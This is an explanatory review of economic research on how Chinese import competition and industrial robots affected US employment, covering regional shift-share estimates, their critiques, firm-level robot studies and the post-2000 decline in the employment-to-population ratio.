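Comparing regions might separate the jobs lost to imports from those lost to machines, which national productivity figures cannot do. Between 1991 and 2007, the share of American spending on goods that went to Chinese imports rose from 0.6 to 4.6 percent, rising fastest after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The growth was concentrated in labor-intensive products such as toys, shoes, luggage and furniture. Factories making the same product tend to cluster, so some towns faced far more of this competition than others.

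*The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) compared 722 commuting zones, groups of counties within which most people both live and work. The paper shaped the debate about the surge in Chinese imports, which economists now call the China shock.

### Measuring a region's exposure

Nobody records which American region loses sales when a Chinese toy arrives at a port. Autor and colleagues therefore divided each industry's import growth among regions according to where the industry's American workers were:

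exposure per worker = sum over industries of (region's share of the industry's national employment × growth in US imports from China) ÷ total workers in the region.

An invented region has 100,000 workers, of whom 10,000 work in three manufacturing industries.

| Industry | Workers in the region | Workers in the country | Region's share | Growth in US imports from China | Amount assigned to the region |
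|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 5,000 | 500,000 | 1% | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Toys | 1,000 | 50,000 | 2% | $2 billion | $40 million |
| Chemicals | 4,000 | 800,000 | 0.5% | $2 billion | $10 million |

The total is $150 million, or $1,500 per worker. If a second region of the same size has 10,000 chemical workers and no other manufacturing, its exposure is only $250 per worker. Both regions have the same number of factory workers, so a general decline in manufacturing would affect them about equally, but their exposure differs because their factories make different products.

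Import growth can also reflect conditions in the United States. If Americans start buying more furniture, imports rise and American furniture factories hire, which makes imports look harmless. Autor and colleagues therefore used an instrument, recalculating each region's exposure from the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, and from the region's employment ten years earlier. A furniture boom confined to the United States would not raise Chinese sales in Germany. Using the instrument made the estimated effect of imports about three and a half times as large.

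The instrument fails if some other shock hit the same industries in all the rich countries at once. Housing booms in several of them could have raised demand for building materials, for example, but leaving out steel, glass and cement barely changed the result. New technology is harder to rule out. If it had weakened labor-intensive industries throughout the rich world, China would have sold more to all these countries, and the estimates would have included the effect of technology in the effect of trade. Autor and colleagues conceded that they could not exclude this. Their main counterargument was that the export surge came largely from changes in China, where market reforms were under way and manufacturing productivity grew by about 8 percent a year from 1998 to 2007, twice the American rate.

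### The estimated losses

For each extra $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade, the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing fell by 0.596 percentage points. The two invented regions differ by $1,250, so the share would fall by an extra 0.75 points in the first. If that region had 150,000 working-age people, the extra loss would be about 1,100 manufacturing jobs.

To test whether exposed regions were already in decline, Autor and colleagues compared later import exposure with earlier changes in manufacturing employment. They found no clear relationship in the 1980s, and in the 1970s the regions later hit by imports had been doing better than others. A long-running decline therefore does not explain the result, although another cause that began in the 1990s still could.

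"The China Syndrome" estimates national losses by multiplying the regional effect by the average growth in exposure, then cutting the result by about half because it attributes only 48 percent of the variation in import growth to changes in China's ability to supply goods. By this estimate, 548,000 manufacturing jobs were lost between 1990 and 2000 and 982,000 between 2000 and 2007, which accounts for about a fifth of the decline in manufacturing's share of employment from 1990 to 2007.

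*Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2016) extended the estimates to 2011 and to the rest of the economy.

| Method | Losses included | Jobs lost, 1999–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing industries | Manufacturers competing directly with Chinese imports | 560,000 |
| Comparing industries | The same, plus their suppliers and the suppliers' suppliers | 1.98 million |
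| Comparing regions | All local employment, including businesses that depend on local spending | 2.37 million |

The direct losses were about 10 percent of the fall in manufacturing employment over those years. Including suppliers raised the estimated losses within manufacturing to 985,000 jobs and added 994,000 elsewhere, because mines, wholesalers and repair firms lose business when factories close.

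The regional comparison was meant to include two further effects. When a toy factory closes, its workers may find jobs in construction, which faces no Chinese competition. But they also have less money to spend on their homes, so builders may need fewer people. Acemoglu and colleagues found almost no change in employment in industries not exposed to Chinese competition, and concluded that the loss of spending had canceled out the new hiring. But the estimate is imprecise, and its margin of error includes gains in other local services large enough to replace about two-thirds of the lost jobs.

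### Regions with routine work

These papers estimated the effect of imports but did not set it beside that of technology. Autor, Dorn and Hanson, in *Untangling Trade and Technology* (2015), put both in the same regression. They needed a measure of how vulnerable each region was to computers, and they built it from the Labor Department's 1977 ratings of the tasks in each occupation:

routine intensity = ln(routine tasks) − ln(manual tasks) − ln(abstract tasks).

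A clerk who scores 8 for routine tasks and 2 each for manual and abstract tasks has an intensity of 0.69. A manager who scores 2 for routine, 1 for manual and 8 for abstract tasks has an intensity of −1.39. The researchers classed occupations as routine if they fell in the most routine third of 1980 employment, then calculated the share of each region's workers who held such jobs.

A region's mix of occupations in 1990 could already reflect the effects of computers or recent local troubles. The instrument for a region's share of routine jobs was therefore the share predicted by its industries in 1950, three decades before computers spread widely.

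The two kinds of exposure were concentrated in different places. Routine jobs were common in the factories around the Great Lakes and in the offices of New York, Chicago and Dallas. Import exposure was highest in areas that made furniture, toys, clothing and shoes, many of them in Tennessee, Mississippi, North Carolina and nearby states. Weighted by population, the correlation between the two measures was almost exactly zero, which makes it much easier to separate their effects in a regression.

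The table gives the estimated effects for 1990 to 2007, in percentage points of the working-age population per decade.

| Type of job | $1,000 more in imports per worker | 1 point more of employment in routine jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Routine (production, clerical, sales) | −0.48 | −0.36 |
| Manual (repair, farm work, services) | −0.22 | +0.01 |
| Abstract (managers, professionals, technicians) | −0.14 | +0.15 |
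| All jobs | −0.83 | −0.21 |

Imports reduced employment in all three groups, though the estimate for abstract jobs could be due to chance. A factory that loses its customers needs fewer accountants, engineers and managers as well as fewer machine operators. Production workers accounted for only about half of the manufacturing jobs lost to imports. A firm that installs computers still has its customers, so it may hire for other jobs as it cuts routine ones. Autor and colleagues concluded that computers had polarized employment, moving it from routine jobs toward better- and worse-paid ones, without reducing the total.

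The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is stronger than for the second. The fall in routine jobs is statistically clear, but the gains in other jobs are not, and at face value they replace less than half of the loss. The total effect of −0.21 has a standard error of 0.25. The size of the effect depends on how much regions differ. The gap in routine employment between regions at the 75th and 25th percentiles averaged about 3.7 points, which implies a difference in employment of nearly 0.8 points per decade. The same comparison for imports, with a gap of about $1,100, gives 0.9 points. The best estimates of the two effects are therefore similar in size, but only the estimate for imports is precise enough to rule out zero.

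Other results in the paper do support a neutral effect. When Autor and colleagues measured routine work separately in manufacturing and in the rest of the economy, the estimated effects on total employment in each were slightly positive. But these estimates were also imprecise, so although the paper found no net loss from computers, it did not rule one out.

The paper did find a net loss for women, whose employment differed by 1.8 points per decade between the same two kinds of region. Men also lost routine jobs, but growth in managerial and professional work, which women did not see, made up for it.

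The timing of the effects also differed. In manufacturing, regions with more routine work lost production jobs fastest in the 1980s, more slowly in the 1990s and not at all after 2000. Outside manufacturing, the effect on routine jobs more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2000s. The decline in computers' measured effect on production work is some of the best evidence against blaming them for the sudden collapse of factory employment after 2000, when competition from China was strongest.

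### Disputes over the regional estimates

The original margins of error were too small. Autor and colleagues allowed for shared economic shocks among regions in the same state, but treated a furniture town in North Carolina and one in Mississippi as independent, even though a fall in demand for wooden furniture would hurt both. Adão, Kolesár and Morales showed in 2019 that this problem affects shift-share designs in general. Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2018), in *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs*, dealt with it by running an equivalent regression across industries instead of regions. The standard error of the main estimate rose from 0.099 to 0.114, but the estimated effect of −0.596 was still well away from zero. A more cautious method widened the range of plausible effects by another 30 to 50 percent, mostly in the direction of larger losses.

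*A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2024) describes two conditions under which the comparison can work. The first is that regions' industry mixes are unrelated to anything else that changes local employment. This is implausible here, because whatever happens to furniture makers, including automation, affects employment in a region that makes furniture. The second is that the national changes are as good as random across industries. If a government handed out subsidies to many industries by lottery, the average subsidy in each region would also be random, however much the regions differed.

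The China shock papers rely on import growth across industries being unrelated to other influences such as automation. Borusyak and colleagues tested this by checking whether import growth was related to five earlier characteristics of each industry, including its spending on computers and high-tech equipment. Industries with faster import growth had devoted slightly more of their investment to high-tech equipment, but none of the five relationships was statistically significant.

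They did find a problem with how the original regression handled manufacturing as a whole. Autor and colleagues had controlled for manufacturing's share of local jobs, but in a way that assumed manufacturing regions would have declined equally fast in both decades without Chinese imports. If automation had eliminated no factory jobs in the 1990s and a tenth of them in the 2000s, a region with 20 percent of its adults in factories would have lost 2 percentage points in the second decade, and a region with 10 percent would have lost 1. Imports from China also grew faster in the second decade, and regions with more manufacturing received more of them, so the estimated effect of imports could have included some of the jobs lost to automation.

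When Borusyak and colleagues let the overall decline of manufacturing differ by decade, the estimated effect shrank by 55 percent, from −0.596 to −0.267. Other sets of controls gave estimates from −0.29 to −0.43. If nothing else in the national calculation changed, using −0.267 would reduce the estimated loss for 2000 to 2007 from 982,000 jobs to about 440,000. But the new control could also remove part of the real effect, because Chinese competition may have sped up manufacturing's overall decline.

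Scott Winship's *You Autor Know* (2025), a critique for the think tank AEI, collects other studies with smaller estimates. Bloom and colleagues (2024) used only years with a full economic census, when the employment data are better, and their preferred estimate for 1997 to 2007 was 58 percent lower than the estimate from the original years. Jakubik and Stolzenburg (2020) pointed out that some Chinese imports contain American parts. Counting only the value added outside the United States more than halved the implied difference in job losses between a typical region and a more exposed one.

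De Chaisemartin and Lei (2023) questioned the assumption that a given amount of imports has the same effect everywhere. For example, imports might raise employment by 1.5 points in a region with exposure of $1,000 per worker, but by only 1.2 points (0.4 per $1,000) in a region with exposure of $3,000. A regression would link higher exposure to weaker employment growth, which would suggest that imports destroy jobs even though both regions gained. The same error can also hide real losses. According to AEI, two of de Chaisemartin and Lei's three estimates of the effect on manufacturing employment were positive, but all three were imprecise. They weaken confidence in a single national figure but don't show that imports helped.

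AEI also argues that even the original estimate is modest. It compares two regions that each have 200,000 working-age people and 20,000 factory workers, one at the 90th percentile of exposure to Chinese imports and the other at the 10th. By 2007, the more exposed region would have about 2,700 fewer manufacturing jobs than the other. That gap is 1.4 percent of the working-age population, but it is also about one in seven factory jobs, lost within seven years.

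### From regional differences to a national total

This research's estimates of national job losses are its best-known results and its least certain. Comparing regions, like comparing cities or occupations, cancels out anything that raises or lowers employment equally everywhere.

In a hypothetical example, two regions each have a million working-age people. Imports grow by $1,000 per worker in one and by $3,000 in the other, and the estimated effect of each $1,000 is a 0.6 percentage point drop in the employment rate. That estimate is consistent with three very different national outcomes.

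| Effect of imports felt equally in both regions | Less exposed region | More exposed region | National change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.6 points | −1.8 points | −24,000 |
| Cheaper goods and parts add 1.5 points | +0.9 points | −0.3 points | +6,000 |
| Lower spending nationwide removes 0.5 points | −1.1 points | −2.3 points | −34,000 |

The gap between the regions is 1.2 points in every row. The China shock papers multiplied the regional effect by total import growth, which gives the first row and assumes that the common effect is zero. Monetary policy is another possible common effect. If the Federal Reserve cuts interest rates because factories are laying people off, the resulting jobs appear in every region, so a comparison between regions does not measure them.

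Autor and colleagues acknowledged this assumption and defended it by pointing to the trade deficit. If China had spent its export earnings on American goods, exporting regions would have gained what others lost. But in 2007 the United States imported $330 billion of goods from China and exported only $57 billion to it. Acemoglu and colleagues called their total a lower bound, because some of the lost spending would have reduced employment outside the exposed regions. The total is a lower bound only if nationwide losses exceeded any nationwide gains. They inferred that this was so from the lack of new hiring within regions.

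Some later studies looked for employment gains from Chinese trade. According to AEI, Wang and colleagues (2018) separated imports that compete with American producers from imports that American firms use, such as computers and office equipment. They found that Chinese trade reduced manufacturing employment in exposed regions but raised total employment there. Bloom and colleagues also found that growth outside manufacturing more than made up for the factory jobs lost. These studies directly dispute the original finding because they also concern total employment within regions.

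Exports are another possible source of gains. AEI's *The China Shock, Revisited (Again)* (2025) describes research that counted jobs created by American exports to all countries. Export jobs made up for almost all the losses to Chinese imports between 1991 and 2011 when the research compared industries, and gains and losses were roughly equal when it compared regions. These results bear on whether trade as a whole reduced employment, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of Chinese imports, because many of those exports would presumably have grown anyway.

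AEI also objects that the share of working-age people in manufacturing fell by 1.9 percent a year from 1969 to 1999 and by 2.0 percent a year from 1999 to 2019, with no obvious break. But a steady trend can have different causes at different times, and a twenty-year average hides the timing. *The China Syndrome* reports that the share fell by about 2 points in the ten years after 1990 and by another 2 points in only seven years after 2000.

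Strong evidence shows that Chinese imports reduced manufacturing employment in exposed regions, since the estimated losses remain after most of the corrections. How many jobs the country lost to these imports is much less certain, and researchers disagree about whether the imports lowered or raised total employment.

### How places and workers adjusted

Economists had often assumed that workers who lost jobs to imports would move to growing regions or industries. Autor and colleagues found no significant change in the population of exposed regions. Many people who lost work stopped looking for it, and government payments rose. Per person, disability benefits rose more than thirty times as much as payments from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the program Congress created for workers displaced by trade.

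*The China shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2016), a later review of the research, reported that wages and labor force participation in exposed regions stayed low for at least a decade. Workers in exposed industries changed jobs more often and earned less over their lifetimes. The damage also outlasted the growth in imports that caused it. Acemoglu and colleagues found that industries hit hard between 1999 and 2007 kept losing jobs faster than others from 2007 to 2011, even though import competition was then growing most in other industries.

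More recent research on individual workers is less consistently negative. Pierce, Schott and Tello-Trillo (2024), whose results AEI summarizes, found that workers in exposed industries were less likely to remain in manufacturing. Their total employment also seemed to fall, but the effect became positive once the researchers separated imported parts and materials from competing goods.

Slow adjustment makes attribution harder because job losses can continue long after the shock that caused them. An observer who saw a furniture town losing jobs in 2010, when its factories were buying machines and imports had stopped surging, might easily blame the machines for losses that began with imports.

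### What remained unknown about automation

One result in the 2013 paper fits poorly with the idea that technology did little harm to factory employment. The paper's main regression controlled for each region's share of routine jobs. For every extra point of routine employment, manufacturing's share of the working-age population fell by an additional 0.245 points per decade. Between the same two kinds of region as before, the difference is about 0.9 points, compared with about 0.7 points for imports. The 2015 paper found no such effect on manufacturing when it counted only routine jobs within that sector and used the 1950 instrument. The later method suits the question better, but the estimated effect of technology depends on how researchers measure it.

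Both papers also measure how suitable a region's jobs were for computers, not how many machines its employers installed. They would miss any automation that happened at the same pace everywhere. Many routine tasks that a computer can do are also easy to send abroad, so some of the jobs that vanished may have gone to foreign workers.

Removing the imports would not necessarily have saved the jobs, either. As AEI points out, other countries such as Vietnam might have sold more to the United States if China had not, or American manufacturers might have automated faster to keep their prices down, in which case some of those jobs would have gone to machines a few years later.

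The job losses that these studies do not attribute to China cannot be counted as losses to automation either. Of the 5.8 million manufacturing jobs lost between 1999 and 2011, Acemoglu and colleagues attributed about 985,000 to Chinese competition, including its effect on suppliers. The other 4.8 million include jobs lost to the deep recession that began in 2007, to imports from other countries, and to contractors, as well as any lost to automation.

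## Industrial robots and the conflict between firm and regional estimates

Industrial robots allow a more direct test of automation's effects than the share of routine jobs used in the China shock studies, because a trade body, the International Federation of Robotics, counts them. It defines an industrial robot as a machine that works without a human operator and can be reprogrammed for different manual tasks, such as welding, painting and packaging. Looms, cranes and elevators do not qualify. Between 1993 and 2007, the number of robots in the United States and western Europe roughly quadrupled. The United States added about one robot for every thousand workers.

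*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) used counts of industrial robots to study American regions and found that robots reduced both employment and wages. Studies of individual companies, however, often find that those buying robots hire more people. Both results can be true, because a company that buys robots may take business from competitors that then lay people off.

### Estimating a region's exposure to robots

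Nobody counts robots by American region, so Acemoglu and Restrepo used a shift-share measure for the 722 commuting zones in the China studies:

exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of the region's workers × increase in the industry's robots per thousand workers).

"Robots and Jobs" (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) subtracted from its measure of robot adoption the robots an industry would have added just by growing. If an industry had 10 robots per thousand workers and its output grew by 20 percent, the measure excluded the first two robots per thousand workers that it added.

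Suppose car makers add 60 robots per thousand workers and makers of metal products add eight. A region with 5 percent of its workers in cars and 10 percent in metal products has an exposure of 3 + 0.8, or 3.8 robots per thousand workers. A region with no car makers and 15 percent of its workers in metal products has an exposure of 1.2.

An American industry might also buy robots because of its own troubles. If strong unions pushed up wages at car makers, for instance, the companies might both automate and move work elsewhere, and robots would seem to have caused all the job losses. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore based their instrument on other rich countries, as the China studies had. They combined each region's 1970 industry mix with the spread of robots in the same industries in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in robotics.

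### Local and national losses

Between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per thousand workers lowered a region's employment-to-population ratio by 0.39 percentage points and its hourly wages by 0.77 percent, relative to other regions. In the example above, the employment ratio would fall by about one percentage point more in the region with car makers.

The local estimate is about six jobs lost per robot, although Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that a robot does the work of only three people. Much of the loss came from reduced spending by people who had lost jobs or pay. In a closely related estimate, employment fell by 0.45 points, with only 0.16 of that in manufacturing. Most of the rest was in businesses that serve local customers, such as construction, shops and personal services.

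Comparing regions misses the nationwide benefit of cheaper goods. Acemoglu and Restrepo included this benefit by using a model in which robots cut production costs by 30 percent, and estimated a smaller national loss of about 3.3 jobs per robot. The table compares the published results with those of the 2017 working paper, which Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017) summarized for a general audience in *Robots and jobs*.

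| Effect of one more robot per thousand workers | 2017 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Local employment-to-population ratio | −0.37 points | −0.39 points |
| Local wages | −0.73% | −0.77% |
| National employment-to-population ratio | −0.18 to −0.34 points | −0.20 points |
| National wages | −0.25 to −0.5% | −0.42% |
| Total jobs lost nationally | 360,000 to 670,000 | about 400,000 |

The local estimates hardly changed, but the national ones depend much more on the model. The larger 2017 estimate of national employment loss came from a model that allowed only for trade between regions. Also allowing for job losses that spread from factories to local services cut the estimate by almost half.

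### Results from Germany and other countries

Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at Work*, compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. Their instruments relied on robots being better suited to the tasks of some industries than others. They found that robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual labor productivity growth and did not significantly reduce total employment, although the share of low-skilled workers fell. *Robotisation, employment and industrial growth intertwined across global value chains* also found no significant effect on industrial employment from 2000 to 2014.

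Comparing industries can miss effects on the shops and builders around a factory, so these results do not directly contradict the American ones. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) offers a closer comparison because it applies Acemoglu and Restrepo's method to German regions from 1994 to 2014. Germany had far more robots per worker than the United States, and its car industry added more than 100 robots per thousand workers over those years.

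German regions exposed to robots lost factory jobs, but the effect was about half the size of the American one, and new service jobs fully offset the loss. *German Robots*, an earlier version of the study, put the loss at two factory jobs per robot. Much of the difference between the countries therefore comes from jobs outside factories. Local services shrank along with manufacturing in exposed American regions, while German firms that provide services to other businesses hired more people.

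Dauth and colleagues also followed individual workers. Factory workers became more likely to stay with their employer, often in a new and better-paid occupation. Young people entering the labor force bore most of the displacement, starting in services instead of manufacturing. Average earnings hardly changed, but workers who had to leave their plant lost significant earnings. The displacement was concentrated in regions with weaker unions, which suggests that labor institutions explain part of the difference from the United States, though regions with strong and weak unions may differ in other ways.

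### Growing adopters and shrinking rivals

*Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) studied 55,390 French manufacturers. Only 598 of them bought robots between 2010 and 2015, but these firms accounted for about 20 percent of manufacturing employment. Total hours worked grew by 10.9 percent more at adopters than at similar firms in the same industry. Labor's share of income and the proportion of employees working in production both fell at the adopters.

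Firms that adopt robots can grow even while robots reduce total employment in their industry. In a hypothetical industry, one firm with 100 workers buys robots, cuts its prices and wins orders from its rivals. It needs fewer workers for each product but sells so much more that it hires 10. The rivals, which have 150 workers between them, lose those orders and lay off 15.

| | Workers before | Workers after | Change |
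|---|---|---|---|
| Adopter | 100 | 110 | +10% |
| Rivals | 150 | 135 | −10% |
| Whole industry | 250 | 245 | −2% |

A study of firms finds that the adopter grew by 20 percentage points more than its rivals. This difference overstates even the adopter's own gain, because the robots also harmed the rivals it is compared with. If all these firms are in one region, a regional study finds a net loss of five jobs.

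The regional study can find a loss even if the adopter and its rivals are in different parts of the country. Acemoglu and Restrepo's measure assigns an industry's robots to every region that makes the product, whether or not the local firms bought any, so it captures the combined effect on adopters and rivals. If the rivals are abroad, however, the country with the robots gains 10 jobs and the 15 lost jobs are in other countries. This may be one reason robots did less harm to employment in Germany, whose manufacturers export heavily.

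Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo measured the effect on rivals by calculating how much of each firm's market belonged to companies that had bought robots. When that share was 10 percentage points higher, the firm's employment fell by 2.5 percent. For manufacturing as a whole, they estimated that the adopters' growth raised employment by 0.7 percent and their rivals' losses reduced it by 3.9 percent, a net fall of 3.2 percent. They noted that a Spanish study had also found losses among adopters' rivals and another had found negative effects on employment in French regions.

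The size of the French loss is uncertain. Given the margin of error for the effect on rivals, their losses could have subtracted from about 0.6 to 7 percent. The calculation also leaves out jobs that cheaper goods may have created in other industries.

### Which firms buy robots

Firms that adopted robots may also have grown for unrelated reasons. Suppose a firm with 100 workers wins a large contract that would take 125 workers with its existing methods. It buys robots and needs only 110. Comparing its workforce before and after would show 10 new jobs, but the firm would have added 25 without the robots, so they reduced its employment by 15.

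The French firms that bought robots were unusual. The online appendix to *Competing with Robots* reports that 12 of the 21 firms with more than 5,000 workers bought them, compared with 1.9 percent of firms with between 10 and 250. The paper controls for each firm's size, productivity, industry and location in 2010, but these records do not show whether a manager expected orders to rise. It acknowledges that firms with more potential to grow may be more likely to buy robots.

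The same problem affects the estimate for rivals. If the adopter in the example would have won the contract without robots, its competitors would have lost those orders anyway. Attributing their layoffs to automation would then exaggerate the harm, just as attributing the adopter's growth to automation would exaggerate the benefit. Adding up the gains and losses within an industry accounts for business taken from rivals, but it does not show how much of that business moved because of the robots.

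### Objections to the American estimates

Car makers owned 38 percent of the robots in Acemoglu and Restrepo's data, and car jobs alone explain 67 percent of the variation in exposure between regions. Anything else that hurt car-making regions, such as foreign competition or poor labor relations, could therefore look like an effect of robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo responded by separating exposure to robots in the car industry from exposure to robots in other industries. One more robot per thousand workers reduced the employment ratio by 0.46 percentage points in the first case and 0.37 in the second. The second estimate is less precise but still clearly different from zero. Leaving out the ten most exposed commuting zones, most of them in Michigan, made the overall estimate larger. The car industry therefore does not produce the result by itself, though it makes the estimate much more precise.

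The robot counts are also crude. About 30 percent of robots were not classified by industry, so Acemoglu and Restrepo distributed them in proportion to the rest. The federation gave no industry breakdown for the United States before 2004, and its American figures covered all of North America. To estimate the effect of actual American robots from 1990 to 2007, they had to scale up the growth recorded between 2004 and 2007. A different way of filling the gap gave nearly the same answer (−0.40 instead of −0.39), and so did weighting robots by price. They also argued that the instrument corrects for errors in the American figures, but it does so only if those errors are unrelated to errors in the European figures, which the same organization compiled.

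*Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) uses later data, from 2004 to 2016, and a similar European instrument. It also estimates the effect on employment from 2010 to 2016 alone, because a change in how robots were reported could distort the comparison.

Exposed regions may already have been declining before the robots arrived. In their main test, Acemoglu and Restrepo found no relationship between a region's later exposure to robots and its change in employment from 1970 to 1990. But when small regions count as much as large ones, the estimated relationship is −0.22 points, with a margin of error of about 0.30. The test therefore cannot rule out an earlier decline of about 0.51 points, nearly as large as the estimated effect of robots in the same kind of comparison (−0.52). However, the estimated effect of robots was still −0.55 after controlling for each region's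 earlier change in employment, which is evidence against a simple continuation of an old decline.

The European instrument could also reflect other changes that affected the same industries across rich countries. Falling demand is unlikely to be one of them, because industries that added more robots also increased their value added. Competition from Mexico is a more plausible one. According to *Robots and Job Evidence* (2022), the correlation between regions' exposure to robots and to Mexican imports was 0.43, compared with 0.05 for Chinese imports. Acemoglu and Restrepo replied that controlling for Mexican imports and for offshoring made little difference to their estimates.

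Other new technology is harder to separate from robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo controlled for each industry's total investment and its spending on information technology, and the estimated effect of robots barely changed. If anything, regions whose industries spent more on information technology or on investment overall tended to gain jobs. But total investment includes new buildings as well as single-purpose machines that replace workers. If factories that bought robots also bought more of those machines, the estimate would include some of the machines' effect. The job losses would still be due to automation, but dividing them by the number of robots would overstate how many jobs each robot eliminated.

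Acemoglu and Restrepo's most important control is the share of local employment in textiles, paper and printing. Firms in these industries bought few robots and were losing jobs for unrelated reasons. Without the control, those losses make regions with few robots look worse, and the estimated effect of robots on employment shrinks by about 30 percent.

### Reviews of the evidence

*Robots vs. Workers* (Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic, 2025) combined 644 estimates of robots' effect on employment from 33 studies and found that the overall relationship was minimal. The employment results were worse in the United States, in manufacturing and in middle-skilled occupations. The paper also found little effect on wages, and some sign that journals had favored studies reporting wage losses.

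Other reviews focus on wages. In *Robots and wages* (2025), Jurkat, Klump and Schneider collected 2,468 estimates from 55 papers to find out why the results were mixed. Researchers writing in Asia Times reported that the average of 2,586 estimates from 52 studies was close to zero and too small to matter economically.

Robots can affect employment even when the average estimate is close to zero. In the invented industry, employment rose by 10 percent at the firm that adopted robots and fell by 2 percent across the industry. Both figures are correct, but their average, a gain of 4 percent, describes neither the firm nor the industry. A review that combines studies of firms, industries and regions can run into the same problem. Combining countries can also hide real losses in one of them, and the American results stand out from the rest.

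The benefits of robots may also be smaller than early studies suggested. Schneider (2025), in *Do robots boost productivity?*, reviewed more than 1,800 estimates from 85 studies and concluded that robots had given productivity a small boost at best. The published results were strongly biased toward gains. Small savings would leave little to offset the displacement of workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo assumed a 30 percent cut in costs in their national estimate, although they reported that reasonable changes to their assumptions made little difference.

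The American estimates also vary with the period. The local employment loss from one more robot per thousand workers was 0.59 points for 2000 to 2007, but only 0.25 points for 1990 to 2014. Moving the end year of the main estimates from 2007 to 2014 reduced the employment loss but increased the fall in wages from 0.77 to 1.13 percent. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggested that lower pay may have allowed some employment to recover. Their national estimates range from 0.15 to 0.34 points. For Germany, the best estimate of the effect on total employment is about zero.

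## The fall in American employment and participation after 2000

Economists have used the estimates for Chinese imports and robots to help explain the fall in the share of Americans who have jobs. The employment-to-population ratio for people aged 16 and over fell from 64.3 percent in 1999 to 59.7 percent in 2016. Over long periods this ratio has generally moved with the participation rate, which also counts people who are looking for a job.

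*Explaining the Decline in the US Employment-to-Population Ratio* (Abraham and Kearney, 2020) reviews research on the possible causes and estimates how much several of them contributed to the decline between 1999 and 2018. The ratio had recovered to 60.4 percent by 2018, but it was still 5.3 percentage points lower than in 1999 for men and 2.5 points lower for women. Employment among men aged 25 to 54 had been falling since about 1970, but women's employment rose fast enough to hide this in the overall ratio until the late 1990s. Explaining the overall decline therefore means explaining both why women's gains stopped and why men's losses continued.

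### The effect of aging

An aging population lowers the overall employment rate even if people of every age are as likely to work as before. Suppose 80 percent of adults under 55 have jobs and 40 percent of older adults do. If 75 out of 100 adults are under 55, 60 of them work, as do 10 of the 25 older adults, so the overall rate is 70 percent. If the number under 55 drops to 65, 52 of them work, as do 14 of the 35 older adults, and the overall rate falls to 66 percent.

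The American population changed in a similar way as the large generation born after the Second World War grew older.

| Age | Had a job, 1999 | Had a job, 2018 | Share of adults, 1999 | Share of adults, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–24 | 59.0% | 50.5% | 16.4% | 14.7% |
| 25–34 | 81.3% | 79.2% | 18.3% | 17.3% |
| 35–44 | 82.3% | 80.4% | 21.5% | 15.7% |
| 45–54 | 80.5% | 78.5% | 17.1% | 16.0% |
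| 55–64 | 57.7% | 63.1% | 11.1% | 16.3% |
| 65 and over | 11.9% | 18.9% | 15.6% | 19.9% |

Combining the 1999 employment rates with the 2018 population gives an overall rate of 60.3 percent, 4 points lower than in 1999. Using narrower age groups and separating men from women, Abraham and Kearney estimate that the change in population lowered the rate by 3.8 points, equal to the whole decline. Other changes also mattered but happened to cancel out. Falling employment among people under 55 lowered the rate by another 2.7 points. Rising employment among older people raised it by 1.6 points, and the growing size of the groups whose employment was rising raised it by about 1 more.

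Aging looks less important once education is included. Americans were becoming better educated, and people with more education are more likely to work. When Abraham and Kearney also grouped people by education, changes in the population lowered the employment-to-population ratio by only 2.6 points, while falling employment within the groups under 55 lowered it by 3.2 points. About 1 point of that 3.2 came from students aged 16 to 24, who had become much less likely to hold a job while studying. Another 1.5 points came from people aged 25 to 54 who had finished high school but not a four-year degree.

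### How studies become national estimates

Abraham and Kearney estimated a cause's national effect by calculating how many more people would have had jobs in 2018 without it, then dividing that number by the adult population of about 258 million. A million lost jobs therefore lowers the employment-to-population ratio by about 0.39 percentage points. The table compares the published estimates with those in a May 2018 presentation, *Explaining the Decline in the U.S. Employment-to-Population Ratio* (Abraham and Kearney, 2018), which covered the years to 2016.

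| Cause | May 2018 version, 1999–2016 | Published version, 1999–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese imports | 1.04 points | 0.92 points |
| Industrial robots | 0.55 points | 0.43 points |
| Disability benefits | 0.20 points | 0.17 points |
| Higher minimum wages | 0.20 points | 0.10 points |
| Imprisonment | 0.13 points | 0.12 points |

For imports, Abraham and Kearney started from the estimate by Acemoglu and colleagues that Chinese competition had eliminated 2.37 million jobs by 2011. In the earlier version, they assumed that imports had continued to eliminate jobs at the same rate, which raised the total to 2.65 million by 2016. They dropped that assumption after Bloom and colleagues found no net job losses from Chinese imports between 2007 and 2015. With the assumption, the published figure would have been about 1.2 points.

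The robot estimate multiplies the number of robots by 5.6 jobs lost per robot, a figure from the 2017 working paper by Acemoglu and Restrepo. The May 2018 version applied that figure to all of the roughly 250,000 robots in the country, including those installed before 1999. In a later column, *The secular decline in US employment over the past two decades*, Abraham and Kearney lowered the estimate to 0.37 points, about what the calculation gives if it counts only the increase since 1999. The published version counts an increase of about 200,000 robots up to 2018 and still uses the 2017 figure, which gives 1.1 million lost jobs. With the later estimate of 3.3 jobs lost per robot, the contribution would be about 0.26 points.

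The main federal disability program had 3.66 million more recipients in 2018 than in 1999. Abraham and Kearney calculated that population growth and aging accounted for all but 1.32 million of the increase. They then used a study of applicants whose approval depended on whether their examiner was strict or lenient. Among these applicants, receiving benefits lowered the chance of working two years later by 28 percentage points. Abraham and Kearney applied the study's results by age and estimated that there were about 256,000 fewer workers as a result. A similar calculation for veterans' disability payments added 183,000.

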